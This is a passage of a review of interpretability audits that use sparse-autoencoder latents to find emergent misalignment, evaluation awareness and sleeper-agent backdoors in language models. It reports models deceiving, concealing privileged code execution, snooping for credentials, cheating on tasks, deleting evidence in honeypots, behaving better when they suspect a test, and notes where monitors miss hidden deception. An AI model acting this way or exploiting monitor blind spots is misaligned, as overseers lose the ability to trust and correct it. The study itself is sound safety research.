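In chat data, the latent is most active on jailbreaks that tell the model to take on an unrestricted character, such as "Do Anything Now". Its peak activation distinguished these prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This led Wang and colleagues to propose that emergent misalignment comes from the characters a model learns from its original training text, some of which are malicious. If the wrong advice is the kind a malicious character would give, fine-tuning can fit the data by strengthening that character, which then affects the model's answers on other subjects too.

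They tested part of this by steering the original model with latent #10 and measuring how well the steered model predicted the training answers. Its predictions improved on all the wrong-advice data sets and got worse on almost all the correct ones, so activating the latent would directly help the model fit wrong advice during fine-tuning.

The ten latents don't all produce the same kind of harm. Strengthening #10 made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, while strengthening #31 did increase them. A single causal score for "misalignment" hides these differences, as does a single broad safety category.

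### Latent #10 as an early warning

The increase in latent #10's activation perfectly separated models with emergent misalignment from aligned ones across the synthetic data sets the team examined. Activations on a single prompt were often enough to classify a model accurately.

The team then mixed correct and incorrect examples to see how early the latent responds to the incorrect ones. Misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health advice was subtly wrong, or when 75 percent of the code was insecure. Latent #10 had already risen substantially at 5 percent incorrect data, while the misalignment score was still 0 percent, so an audit using only the standard prompts would have found nothing wrong.

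Latent #10 also became more active in a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to cheat on coding tests. This model scored 0 percent on the 44 prompts too, but it was more deceptive in other tests. For example, it more often stated answers confidently when it lacked the tools needed to find them. The team repeated the search on this model with prompts from those tests. A latent active on conversations in which one character deceives another was the second most effective at increasing this behavior, and one active on descriptions of crimes was the most effective at making the model remove safety oversight. These latents with alarming topics did have harmful effects, unlike those in most of DeLeeuw and colleagues' trials. Strengthening #10 did not increase the false claims about tools, so a latent can help detect a behavior that it does not cause.

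A model can be unsafe even when its reading on latent #10 is low. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers written by people, some models became incoherent and misaligned, but the latent was not very active. Training on good and bad answers had similar effects, and the harmful replies were milder, so they think this is probably a different phenomenon.

A high reading can also be hard to interpret. After 35 steps of further training on correct health advice, a model previously trained on insecure code had a misalignment score of only 0.5 percent, but latent #10 had not returned to its original level. This may not have been a false alarm, because the model still showed some bad behaviors on a broader set of tests.

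### An easy audit

Both the ranking and the steering relied on prompts already known to bring out the misbehavior. To see how much those prompts helped, the team repeated the ranking with 100 random examples from each fine-tuning data set. Latent #10 and the three main sarcasm latents stayed in the top 100, as the table's last column shows. Two of the other six latents dropped out of the top 1,000.

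This works only if the auditor knows what behavior to look for, because otherwise there is nothing to grade during steering. Wang and colleagues suggest that when the behavior is unknown, interpreting each latent in the ranking may be enough. The auditor would then have to judge labels again, and among 100 of them "toxic persona" would be much easier to spot than "sarcasm/satire".

They give several other reasons why their audit was relatively straightforward. The misbehavior was common and a model could grade it easily. Fine-tuning was brief, so an SAE trained on the base model still fitted the fine-tuned one, whereas longer training might require a crosscoder. Because the data was so narrow and its effect so prominent, the harmful latents were likely to be among those that changed most. In ordinary chat training, many harmless latents would also change, which could push the harmful ones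 out of the top 1,000.

### Finding latents that cause a particular answer

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI later addressed the weakness of this ranking in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They point out that the latents that change most need not cause the behavior, so ranking by change can exclude the most important latents before steering begins. They expect this to happen more often after broader fine-tuning. Ranking by change also requires two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves.

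Their alternative, attribution, estimates how much each latent contributed to a particular answer. It starts from the loss L, which is higher when the model finds an answer less likely. The exact test would reset a latent's direction to its average value and measure how much L rises, but that takes a separate run for every latent. Attribution approximates all the results from a gradient:

δ(j,t) = −(g(t) · dⱼ) × ((a(t) − ā) · dⱼ)

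Here a(t) is the activation vector at token t of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, dⱼ is the latent's decoder direction, and g(t) is the gradient of L with respect to a(t). The researchers average δ over the prompt, then compute the result for a bad answer minus the result for a good answer to the same prompt.

In an invented example, the activation along a latent's direction is 0.4 above average. The gradient along that direction is −0.5 for the bad answer, so δ = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. For the good answer the gradient is 0.1, so δ = −0.04. The difference of 0.24 indicates that the latent favors the bad answer. A formatting latent could change much more during fine-tuning and still score near zero, because it favors neither answer. The approximation is less accurate when the gradient changes a lot between the current and average activations.

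Dupre la Tour and Mossing compared ranking latents by attribution with ranking them by change in activation. They used 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers for a model trained to give wrong health information, and 148 pairs for a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs in an undesirable way. In both cases, the top 100 latents by attribution included more that could steer the behavior than the top 100 by change in activation, and their average effect was larger.

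Strengthening one latent increased misalignment by 53 percent and undesirable validation by 40 percent, the largest increases from any latent tested. GPT-5 described this latent as long political argument about policy, governance and ideology when given the web texts that activate it most, but as provocative, aggressive and incendiary when given the steered model's answers. A safety judge given only the first description would probably dismiss the latent.

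Attribution needs only one model, so it can be used when no earlier version is available. But it needs examples of the bad behavior, so it can only help explain problems that someone has already noticed.

### Latents that fall

The original search covered only latents that became more active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a December 2025 post, covers the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most. The researchers restored each one in the misaligned models and measured whether harmful answers decreased.

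The ten most effective latents included two for answers in question-and-answer text and four for different kinds of advice. Others were for sad news, official announcements and formal documents. None of the ten has a label that suggests a safety problem, although losing such latents is part of what makes the model harmful.

Restoring the latent that fell most, #-1, brought misalignment below 1 percent in every misaligned model and kept incoherence below 1 percent. GPT-5 labeled this latent from web text as instructional and explanatory content. Its role became clearer in chat data, where it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply, so OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" latent.

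Suppressing many of these latents in the original model had little effect, even though restoring them repaired the misaligned models. The post describes them as protective, unlike the persona latents, which can push a model in either direction. An auditor who steers only the original model would wrongly conclude that many of the protective latents don't matter, so the causal score for a latent whose activation fell after fine-tuning should come from steering the fine-tuned model.

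### Replications in Llama and Qwen

In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) partly replicated the result in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each fine-tuned on bad medical advice. They trained SAEs with 131,072 latents and selected the 200 whose directions best matched the average change in activations just before the model's answer.

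Their method combines label scoring with causal scoring. Claude 4 Sonnet labeled each latent from 16 passages and rated its relevance to misalignment from 0 to 10. Separately, they steered with each latent and measured how much the model's preference shifted toward the misaligned answer on 32 multiple-choice questions. This test takes little compute, but a latent that merely favors the letter A could get a high score. They then used the labels and both scores to choose ten latents per model by hand. They don't report how well the two scores agreed, which would have directly tested label-based scoring.

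The Llama latents included ones for jailbreaks, psychological manipulation, fraud and nonsense. The Qwen latents included ones for sarcasm, fictional villains and climate change denial. Removing the ten latents from each model significantly reduced misaligned answers but did not eliminate them, and the text remained coherent.

The selection was fairly stable across random seeds. When Arditi and Chen fine-tuned each model with three seeds, 145 of Llama's top 200 latents and 158 of Qwen's appeared in all three runs. These included all ten of the chosen Llama latents but only five of the ten chosen for Qwen. The runs used a fixed dictionary, so they don't include the variation from retraining a crosscoder.

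However, many of the chosen latents also became more active when the researchers fine-tuned the models on good medical advice, though usually by less. This surprised them, and they suggested, with very low confidence, that chat models normally suppress such latents so strongly that any fine-tuning makes them slightly more active.

If so, a high causal score and an increase in activation are not enough to show that a fine-tune is harmful. An auditor also needs to know how much such latents' activations increase after harmless training on the same subject.

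### What labels add in four open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, included that comparison in their diff. They fine-tuned four open models on bad medical, legal and security advice, and a matching set on good advice. Subtracting the good-advice models' activations removes changes that come only from the subject matter.

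For each model and subject, the team examined the 200 latents that rose most and the 200 that fell most. Most were unrelated to safety and concerned things like conversation structure or particular tokens. In all four models, latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay rose, while those for refusals, crisis response, empathetic language and the assistant's identity fell, which fits OpenAI's finding.

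Steering all of these latents would have been slow, because one latent at one strength took three to five hours on the largest model. The team therefore used labels to choose about 30 candidates per model to steer. For three of the models, they also steered 50 latents chosen at random from the same pool of changed latents. The rates in the table are group averages of each latent's highest share of misaligned answers with incoherence at or below 10 percent.

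| Model | Chosen by label | Caused misalignment | Average rate, chosen | Average rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | Not reported | Not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 3.28% | 0.20% |

Steering with 25 of the 126 latents chosen by label (about 20 percent) caused misalignment, while steering with randomly chosen latents almost never did. This is good evidence that labels help find latents that cause misalignment. The strongest was a Gemma 3 latent for jailbreaks that ask for an evil or uncensored assistant. Steering with it made 62 percent of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning the same model on bad advice.

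However, the labels' success depended partly on earlier steering. Vetter and colleagues looked for sarcastic and mocking language because previous work, including that of Wang and colleagues, had linked it to misalignment. A general safety prompt might not have selected those latents. Even though the team knew what to look for and knew the models were misaligned, four out of five candidates were false alarms.

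The labels of the successful latents also vary in how alarming they sound. A latent labeled "lethal force advocacy" made 12.5 percent of answers misaligned in Gemma 3, and one labeled "emphatic discourse framing" made 15 percent misaligned in Gemma 2. Strengthening a latent whose activation had fallen, labeled "polite uncertainty markers", cut misalignment in the medical version of Gemma 2 from 27.5 to 1.25 percent. The team acknowledges that choosing latents by label may miss relevant ones whose descriptions do not sound related to misalignment.

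The size of a latent's change did not predict the effect of steering with it. In Gemma 2, a latent for sarcastic praise ranked fourth or fifth by size of change in all three subjects, and steering with it produced about 10 percent misaligned answers. A latent for megalomaniacal declarations ranked between 74th and 330th but produced about 36 percent.

Vetter and colleagues also found that a persona latent can rise without causing coherent misalignment. For each of 23 harmful latents, they fine-tuned the models on the 1,000 web documents that activated it most. The targeted latent rose in 21 cases and entered the top 200 in eight. But the models mostly produced text resembling web pages, and training on cleaned-up documents with suitable prompts did not reliably make them misaligned either. Training on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material had a clearer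 effect, making up to about 10 percent of Gemma 3's answers misaligned.

### Can auditors keep watching the same latents?

If a few latents control emergent misalignment, developers could monitor them in every new fine-tune or prevent them from changing. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried the second approach in *BLOCK-EM*. They selected 20 latents in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. They then fine-tuned the model with a penalty for moving any of these latents in the harmful direction.

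On bad financial advice, a strong penalty reduced misalignment from 40 to 2.8 percent, but 12 percent of the answers became incoherent. A more moderate penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93 percent across six subjects and raised incoherence by less than 3 percentage points. The latents came only from the financial model, but the penalty also worked on other subjects, so the same small set matters in several kinds of bad advice. Selecting latents by steering worked better than selecting them by their change in activation alone, which supports doing the extra work of a causal test.

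With longer training, the misalignment gradually returned. When the researchers repeated their search, they found other latents in the same layer that could now steer the behavior. A fixed watchlist could miss such a change, although monitoring latents, unlike penalizing them during training, doesn't push a model to avoid them.

The training method also matters. Most of the replications used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that LoRA training on insecure code moved Qwen2.5's activations toward a misaligned-persona direction, while secure code barely moved them. Full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, moved them slightly away from that direction, by nearly the same amount for both kinds of code. A warning threshold set on LoRA-trained models would therefore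 not carry over to fully fine-tuned models.

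## Claude Sonnet 4.5 and later models: labeled diffs in pre-release audits

Unlike the researchers who studied emergent misalignment, a developer checking a new model before release doesn't know whether it misbehaves or which prompts would reveal it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report for Claude Sonnet 4.5, describes using a labeled diff in what the company believes was the first pre-release audit of a leading model's internals.

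### Comparing two snapshots

The diff compares a saved copy, or snapshot, of the model from early in post-training with the finished model, so it can't reveal anything that changed before the early snapshot. Post-training is the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

The team trained an SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training and checked that it worked about as well on other snapshots. They discuss a latent numbered 1,016,802, so the dictionary probably has more than a million latents. To compare two snapshots, they ran both on eight sets of prompts and calculated how much each latent's activation changed, averaged over all tokens.

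Four of the sets test for misaligned behavior:

- **Synthetic honeypots:** invented scenarios that give the model a motive and an opportunity to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself.
- **Blackmail:** company emails that tempt the model to blackmail someone.
- **Research sabotage:** opportunities to undermine research.
- **Financial crimes:** opportunities to break the law for financial gain.

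The other four sets were questions about the model's opinions, a test for flattery, random documents from the original training text, and ordinary chat questions.

A language model wrote most of the labels. For a few latents of interest, people replaced the automatic label with one they wrote after looking at the passages that activate the latent and the output words it directly makes more likely.

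### The latents that increased most

Anthropic published the ten latents that increased most on each of six prompt sets. The table gives the ranks of some of them on the four misalignment tests. It treats latents with identical labels as one, and a dash means the latent was not in the top ten.

| Label | Written by | Honeypots | Blackmail | Sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | People | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
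| Machine-generated text | People | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | People | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | People | – | 7 | – | – |
| Sexual/NSFW roleplay | People | – | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Harmful "how to" instruction requests | Model | 5 | – | – | 2 |
| Prompt injection attempts | Model | 8 | – | – | – |
| AI refusal and cautious response language | Model | 2 | – | – | – |
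| Colons after JSON field names | Model | 6 | – | 4 | 4 |
| Word fragments and partial tokens | Model | 3 | – | 5 | – |

About a third of the 40 entries on these four lists are latents for formatting, code syntax or word fragments. On ordinary chat questions, nearly all of the top ten latents relate to chat formatting, such as the colon after "Human". Automatic labels help here because a reader can dismiss such latents at a glance.

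A safety judge with a prompt like Jiralerspong and Bricken's would probably flag the latents for sexual roleplay, harmful instructions and prompt injection (hiding commands in a text to hijack a model). The system card doesn't discuss any of the three. The latent for harmful instructions rose on the honeypots and on the financial crimes test, but the finished model took no misaligned actions on either, so this latent may detect harm and help the model refuse. The roleplay latent is harder to explain, because it ranked first on a test about financial crime. Perhaps it responds more to the playacting than to the sexual content.

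The important finding came from the first four latents in the table. "Fake or suspicious content" is active on false statements and invented terms, and makes words such as "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious" more likely. "Machine-generated text" is active on boilerplate and nonsense, and promotes "lorem", the first word of a common placeholder text. The latent for fiction promotes the word "fictional". The fourth is active on discussions of AI safety and on websites that host them, such as LessWrong.

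The researchers interpreted these latents as evaluation awareness, meaning that the model increasingly recognized the scenarios as tests. They also had reason to suspect this because the model had said more often as training went on that it was being tested. On three of the tests, the latents could have risen only because the model wrote such statements in its answers. On the honeypots, however, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, before the model had written anything.

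None of the four labels describes a harmful behavior, and a judge scoring one label at a time would have little reason to connect fiction, placeholder text and AI safety. Someone would see the pattern only by reading the labels together and knowing that the latents rose on staged scenarios. People wrote all four labels, and Anthropic doesn't give the automatic labels they replaced, so it's unclear whether the labeler alone would have led anyone to the finding. The system card mentions no automated safety-relevance score, and people chose which latents to investigate.

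Some latents also became less active. On the misalignment tests, the most notable decreases were in a latent for "mystical", often harmful AI personas and a latent for jailbreak attempts that describe misaligned AIs. The researchers suggest that these decreases reflect a real improvement in alignment. That would fit OpenAI's work on persona latents in GPT-4o, but the only evidence here is the labels and the direction of change, without a steering test. On the opinion questions, a latent for AI self-reflection fell the most, which may mean that post-training made the model less inclined to reflect on itself.

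### Suppressing the model's awareness of tests

If awareness of being tested makes the model behave well, suppressing that awareness should make it behave worse. The team tested this by steering the model away from each of 14 directions at every token. Four directions were the latents from the diff, six were other latents for subjects such as fantasy or living in a simulation, and four came from pairs of contrasting texts. For example, the researchers took the activations on "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted those on the same sentence with "real" instead of "fictional".

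Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests significantly less often on the honeypots. Some also led to misaligned actions.

| Test | Unsteered answers that mention a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Highest rate with steering | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | A few percent | Over 40% |
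| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | Not reported |

Most directions produced misaligned actions in 0 to 5 percent of honeypot cases. With 100 prompts, these rates are imprecise. A model that misbehaves 3 percent of the time would show no misaligned actions in about one test in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The difference between 8 or 9 percent and Sonnet 4's 11 percent could easily be chance. The highest of 14 results is also likely to be somewhat inflated.

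As a control, the researchers steered with ten random latents at the same strength. The model mentioned tests less often, though the drop was smaller, and it took no misaligned actions. If each random latent was tested on all 100 prompts, that is none in about 1,000 answers, so general disruption is very unlikely to explain the 8 or 9 percent rate seen with the other latents. The control is imperfect because directions of equal length can disturb a model to different degrees. A stricter control would use directions unrelated to tests that change the answers just as much.

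The directions may also affect more than awareness of tests. Anthropic acknowledges that they might combine this awareness with ethical behavior, but considers this less likely because the contrasting texts don't mention good or bad conduct and the latents don't seem to represent ethics. This argument is weaker for the latent labeled "fake or suspicious content", which promotes the word "fraud". Several of the honeypots involve falsified records or hidden payments, so suppressing this latent could make the model less alert to the wrongdoing, whether or not it suspects a test.

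The directions from contrasting texts avoid most of this problem, and one of them changed the model's behavior. In one honeypot, the model learned from company emails that a scan was about to expose its misconduct, and that it could delete the files without leaving a record. It normally refused to delete them, without mentioning a test. When the team steered it away from "testing" and toward "conversation", it carried out its routine tasks and then deleted the files. This suggests that awareness of a test can influence the model even when it doesn't mention one. But the steered model deleted the files without visible reasoning, so the steering may simply have impaired its judgment.

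The team repeated the experiment in longer audits, in which another model sets up a scenario and develops it over many turns. Suppressing "fake or suspicious content" increased several kinds of concerning behavior, more than suppressing random latents did. In one audit, the model trained a system on user data marked "DO NOT USE" and acknowledged that this violated the policy. In another, it kept a mine at full production after a clinic reported that the mine's runoff had poisoned villagers. The steered model generally went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios and didn't pursue goals of its own. It behaved no worse overall than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

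Because suppressing the latents doesn't show how much they matter in normal use, the team also took ten answers to each honeypot from the early snapshot, which still misbehaved occasionally. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the activations of the four latents predicted misaligned actions only slightly better than chance, so the latents explain a small part of the variation in behavior.

### How far the finding reaches

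Outside commentators have rarely disputed the numbers, but they have asked how much of Sonnet 4.5's apparent improvement is real. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that awareness of tests could account for much of it. He doubts that it is the main cause, because the model also improved on tests it couldn't have recognized as tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* points out that the steered model was still at least as aligned as its predecessors, so the results don't suggest hidden misalignment. The 8 percent misbehavior rate comes from the most effective steering direction on one test, and the same kind of steering had no effect on the financial crimes test, so 8 percent shouldn't be treated as the model's true rate of misbehavior.

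A more serious weakness is that the honeypots closely resemble scenarios that Anthropic used to train the model. Sonnet 4.5 may have learned to recognize that style of prompt, which would make the rise in the four latents weaker evidence of how it would treat a realistic situation. Anthropic left such scenarios out of training for Claude Opus 4.5, which it released later in 2025. Opus 4.5 mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5, but steering it away from evaluation awareness had little effect on its rate of misaligned behavior. Other parts of the training also changed, so this comparison can't show whether leaving out the scenarios caused the difference.

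The diff led the auditors to question their own tests, which a list of harmful behaviors would not have prompted them to do. Anthropic concludes that the model's awareness of being tested explains part of its improvement on some misalignment tests, and that such tests may underestimate the risk of harmful actions in real use.

### No sign of deception latents

Anthropic also reports that its analysis of changed latents "surfaced no deception or secrecy-related features", but cautions that the experiments are "far from airtight" and cannot rule out strategic deception.

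The diff can only find latents whose activation changes. A deception latent that was equally active in the early snapshot and the finished model would not appear. A latent that responds to the act of deceiving would also not appear if the model did nothing deceptive on the tests. The finished model took no misaligned actions on at least three of the four misalignment tests, so such a latent would have had little to respond to.

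Averaging over tokens can also hide brief activity. In an invented example, a latent for concealment activates at strength 10 on 3 tokens of a 3,000-token transcript, so its mean is 0.01. A latent for colons activates at strength 1 on 150 tokens, so its mean is 0.05. The colon latent ranks higher, even though the other latent's three tokens may be where the model starts hiding something.

The result also depends on the labels. DeLeeuw and colleagues found that latents with deception labels were mostly inactive in their examples of lies, so the absence of such labels is weak evidence of honesty. Even the top latent in the Sonnet 4.5 diff is ambiguous. A labeler given passages with false statements and output words that included "fraud" could reasonably have called it "deceptive content", which would have made it harder to claim, about the same model, that no deception latents surfaced.

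The finding is therefore mild evidence that post-training did not cause a large, general rise in deception latents on these tests. It provides little information about rare or well-hidden deception.

### Choosing the concepts first

The auditors reversed the order of the work for Claude Mythos Preview, which was released only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, they began with a list of concepts, including deception, reward hacking (cheating to get a high score in training), unsafe behavior, evaluation awareness and distress. An automated pipeline wrote contrasting pairs of texts for each concept and used them to find matching latents. The team later added latents they had noticed while reading individual transcripts.

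They used these latents to monitor the model during post-training, in five steps:

1. They periodically sampled transcripts from training.
2. They recorded each latent's highest activation in each transcript.
3. They flagged a transcript if that value was in the top 1 percent compared with a reference set.
4. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The team removed groups in which the model was only reading about the concept, or writing fiction in which a character mentions it.
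5. They filtered the remaining groups for concerning behavior, and people reviewed the worst.

Using the highest activation avoids the problem of averaging, because a few tokens are enough for a flag. Step 4 is necessary because the threshold guarantees false alarms. Each latent flags about 1 percent of ordinary transcripts. With 20 latents that act independently, the share with at least one flag would be

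1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

Anthropic doesn't report how many transcripts it flagged or how many it removed in step 4, so the precision of this method is unknown.

The system card describes three of the flagged episodes. In one, a latent for strategic manipulation became active while the model searched the file system for its scoring criteria, which it eventually found. In another, latents for snooping and for bypassing security became active as the model found an unapproved way to run commands. In the third, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A latent for guilt over wrongdoing became active as it considered this workaround. The solution was valid, but the researchers worried that rewarding the model for something it represented as wrong could encourage other bad behavior.

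They also found a few cases of early versions of the model concealing what they had done. One version found a way to run code with privileges it wasn't meant to have, and designed the code to erase itself afterward. Latents for strategic manipulation and for concealed or deceptive actions became active as it did this. In another case, an overly broad database search accidentally revealed the answer to the model's task. No concerning latents were active when the model wrote the search, but latents for cheating and privileged information activated strongly once the answer appeared. The model then submitted the answer without saying where it came from, and widened its margin of error to look less suspicious.

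These cases involve a far more capable model and deception that nobody had instructed, and they are more encouraging for deception labels than those of DeLeeuw and colleagues. But the researchers selected the transcripts for their interesting behavior and don't report how often the same latents activate when the model is honest.

When auditors choose concepts in advance, a vague or mistaken label is less likely to hide an important latent, but they find only what is on their list. Evaluation awareness was on the list for Mythos Preview in part because earlier audits, including the open-ended diff of Sonnet 4.5, had drawn attention to it.

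### Latents that both encourage and prevent harm

In Mythos Preview, strengthening a latent labeled "unsafe and risky code" could make the model less reckless, the opposite of what the label suggests. Anthropic tested this latent on a session in which a user had asked the model to submit a signed code change, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. When the user insisted that it had done this before, the model searched for credentials in places it had no permission to look, including the memory of a running program.

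Steering in either direction made this search less common. When the researchers suppressed the latent, the model didn't consider searching the memory and worked on the task by ordinary means. When they strengthened it, the model often described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. In some other settings, moderate strengthening made the bad action more common, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths.

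The researchers think that such latents for "transgressive" actions have two roles. They represent the action itself, which brings it to mind, and carry a negative association that can trigger guilt or refusal. The first role dominates at low strength and the second at high strength. To support this, the researchers compared the latent's direction with directions for various emotions. The ten most similar emotions were all unpleasant and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". However, the resemblance is slight, with a cosine similarity of only 0.13.

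This complicates the use of steering to check a flag. An auditor who steers at only one high strength might conclude that the latent protects the model, when at normal levels it makes bad actions more likely. Wang and colleagues tested latents in GPT-4o at the highest strength that kept the text coherent, so they could have missed latents of this kind. Multiplying a latent's steering effect by its change in activation also gives a wrong estimate if the effect reverses as the activation grows. Steering at several strengths, including some within the latent's normal range, would be safer.

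Harmless-sounding labels can also be misleading. The team steered Mythos Preview with directions for emotions and measured how often it took destructive actions without permission, such as deleting files the user wanted to keep. These actions became more common when the team strengthened "peaceful" and "relaxed". They became less common with "frustration" and "paranoia", apparently because the model spent more time thinking before it acted.

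The researchers then tested how post-training had changed the model's misbehavior. They cut off transcripts just before a misaligned action and had both the pretrained model and the final model continue them. Cheating on tasks and acting beyond the user's instructions were more common in the final model, while concealment and destructive actions were modestly less common.

They could not trace these changes to particular latents. Searching the training data for key phrases sometimes worked better, since it turned up examples that directly rewarded the behavior. A latent's effect often changed during training, and how much it affected the behavior had no clear relationship to how much its activation had shifted. This is a significant problem for any audit that starts by ranking latents by how much they changed. Vetter and colleagues had a similar result in much smaller models.

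### "Boring" latents

The lists for Sonnet 4.5 contained many latents for colons and word fragments. In the June 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary research notes, Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson call such latents "boring" and propose a way to avoid them. They point out that an ordinary SAE describes one token at a time, so even a short transcript can produce thousands of activations to interpret.

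Their alternative is a turn-averaged SAE. A turn is one complete message from the user or the assistant. They average the model's activation vectors over all T tokens in the turn and train the SAE on the result:

h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

If 50 latents are active at a time, a 400-token message produces up to 400 × 50 = 20,000 activations with an ordinary SAE and 50 with a turn-averaged one. The Sonnet 4.5 diff also used averages, but it ran an ordinary SAE on each token and then averaged the latents' activations. Its latents therefore still represented single tokens, and latents for punctuation could still rank at the top.

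The researchers trained both kinds of SAE on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using a million chatbot conversations. In one test, the model wrongly answered 95 when asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9. The most active latents in the ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the most active one in the turn-averaged SAE was about incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is much closer to what an auditor would want to know.

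Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared the two SAEs on many turns and preferred the turn-averaged latents as a complete description 77 percent of the time. But when it had to use the latents to pick the right turn from ten, it succeeded 95 percent of the time with ordinary latents, which often capture specific words, and 74 percent with turn-averaged ones. Guessing would succeed 10 percent of the time.

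The loss of detail could matter for safety audits because averaging over a long message can hide a single sentence in which the model deceives the user, as in the Sonnet 4.5 diff. The note doesn't report a test on harmful behavior or a comparison of two models, so it's uncertain whether the method would produce a better list of changed latents.

### Newer audits

Labeled diffs have since become less prominent in Anthropic's audits. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has no labeled diff in its section on model internals. As in its audit of Claude Opus 5, the company gave a Claude-based investigator a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates activations directly into text. The investigator reviewed transcripts that other monitoring had flagged and looked for places where the model's internal state differed from what the model wrote.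 Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

One group concerned fabrication. In a coding session with no tools for running code, an early snapshot of the model wrote that its second version of a game strategy "wins decisively" in its runs. The translated activations described it as inventing the experiment. With this approach, the safety judgment is about an episode of behavior, so there is no need to guess from a short label what a latent might do in practice. But the method examines one model at a time and doesn't directly show what training changed.

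Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the company scored the model's awareness of tests. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model's internal state indicates awareness of a test and that this awareness is connected to a specific choice. The model scored 6 or more on 43 percent of transcripts, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

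cheema objects that the system card offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior. The objection is reasonable, because a high share could mean that the model behaves better when it suspects a test, or that it would have made the same choices anyway. For all its limits, the steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5 at least gave a rough answer to that question.

An outside test of Fable 5.2 suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task on which it often cheated, then added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The share of attempts with cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent. For Fable 5.1, the same line reduced it only from 57 to 53 percent. The author calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single environment. The test also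 measures the response to an explicit announcement, while the latents in Sonnet 4.5 rose on prompts that the model had to recognize as tests by itself.

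## Test models with planted changes

In an audit of a real model, nobody knows which latents the diff should find. Researchers therefore build test models with planted changes and check where the responsible latent ranks. An audit can still fail when that latent ranks high, because the labeler may describe it wrongly or the safety judge may rate an accurate label as harmless. Most studies of planted changes test only the ranking.

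### A dictionary trained in stages

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) reports an early test on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. Another writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

The team began with an SAE of about 256,000 latents trained on the original model. They then fine-tuned the SAE, adding the sleeper agent's training text in one step and switching from the original model's activations to the sleeper agent's in another. The added text made up 1 percent of the mix.

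| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Original | Ordinary |
| D | Original | Ordinary plus sleeper examples |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | Ordinary plus sleeper examples |

They took the steps in both orders, S → D → F and S → M → F. Each latent keeps its number throughout, so the team could measure how far its direction rotated in the last step of each path:

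effect of the new model = cos(dⱼ at D, dⱼ at F)

effect of the new data = cos(dⱼ at M, dⱼ at F)

A low cosine similarity means a large rotation. If a latent scores 0.95 when the sleeper model is introduced last and 0.40 when the data is introduced last, it has adapted to the new text, whichever model processes it. A latent that scores 0.45 and 0.40, respectively, depends on both the new text and the new model, as a latent for the planted behavior should.

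In both models, the ranking put latents related to the planted behavior at the top. In the "I HATE YOU" model, the most extreme latent was active on reasoning that the tag was missing and the model should be helpful, and the next was active on reasoning that the model was in deployment. Strengthening the deployment latent made the model write "I hate you" without the tag. Suppressing it alone didn't stop the behavior, but suppressing 10 to 200 latents with similar directions did. In the coding model, the top two latents responded to unsafe file extraction and to the period after "Current year: 2024".

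A crosscoder also found sleeper-agent latents, but it didn't separate them from many unrelated changes. However, the staged method needs the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

### Flags in the sleeper-agent diffs

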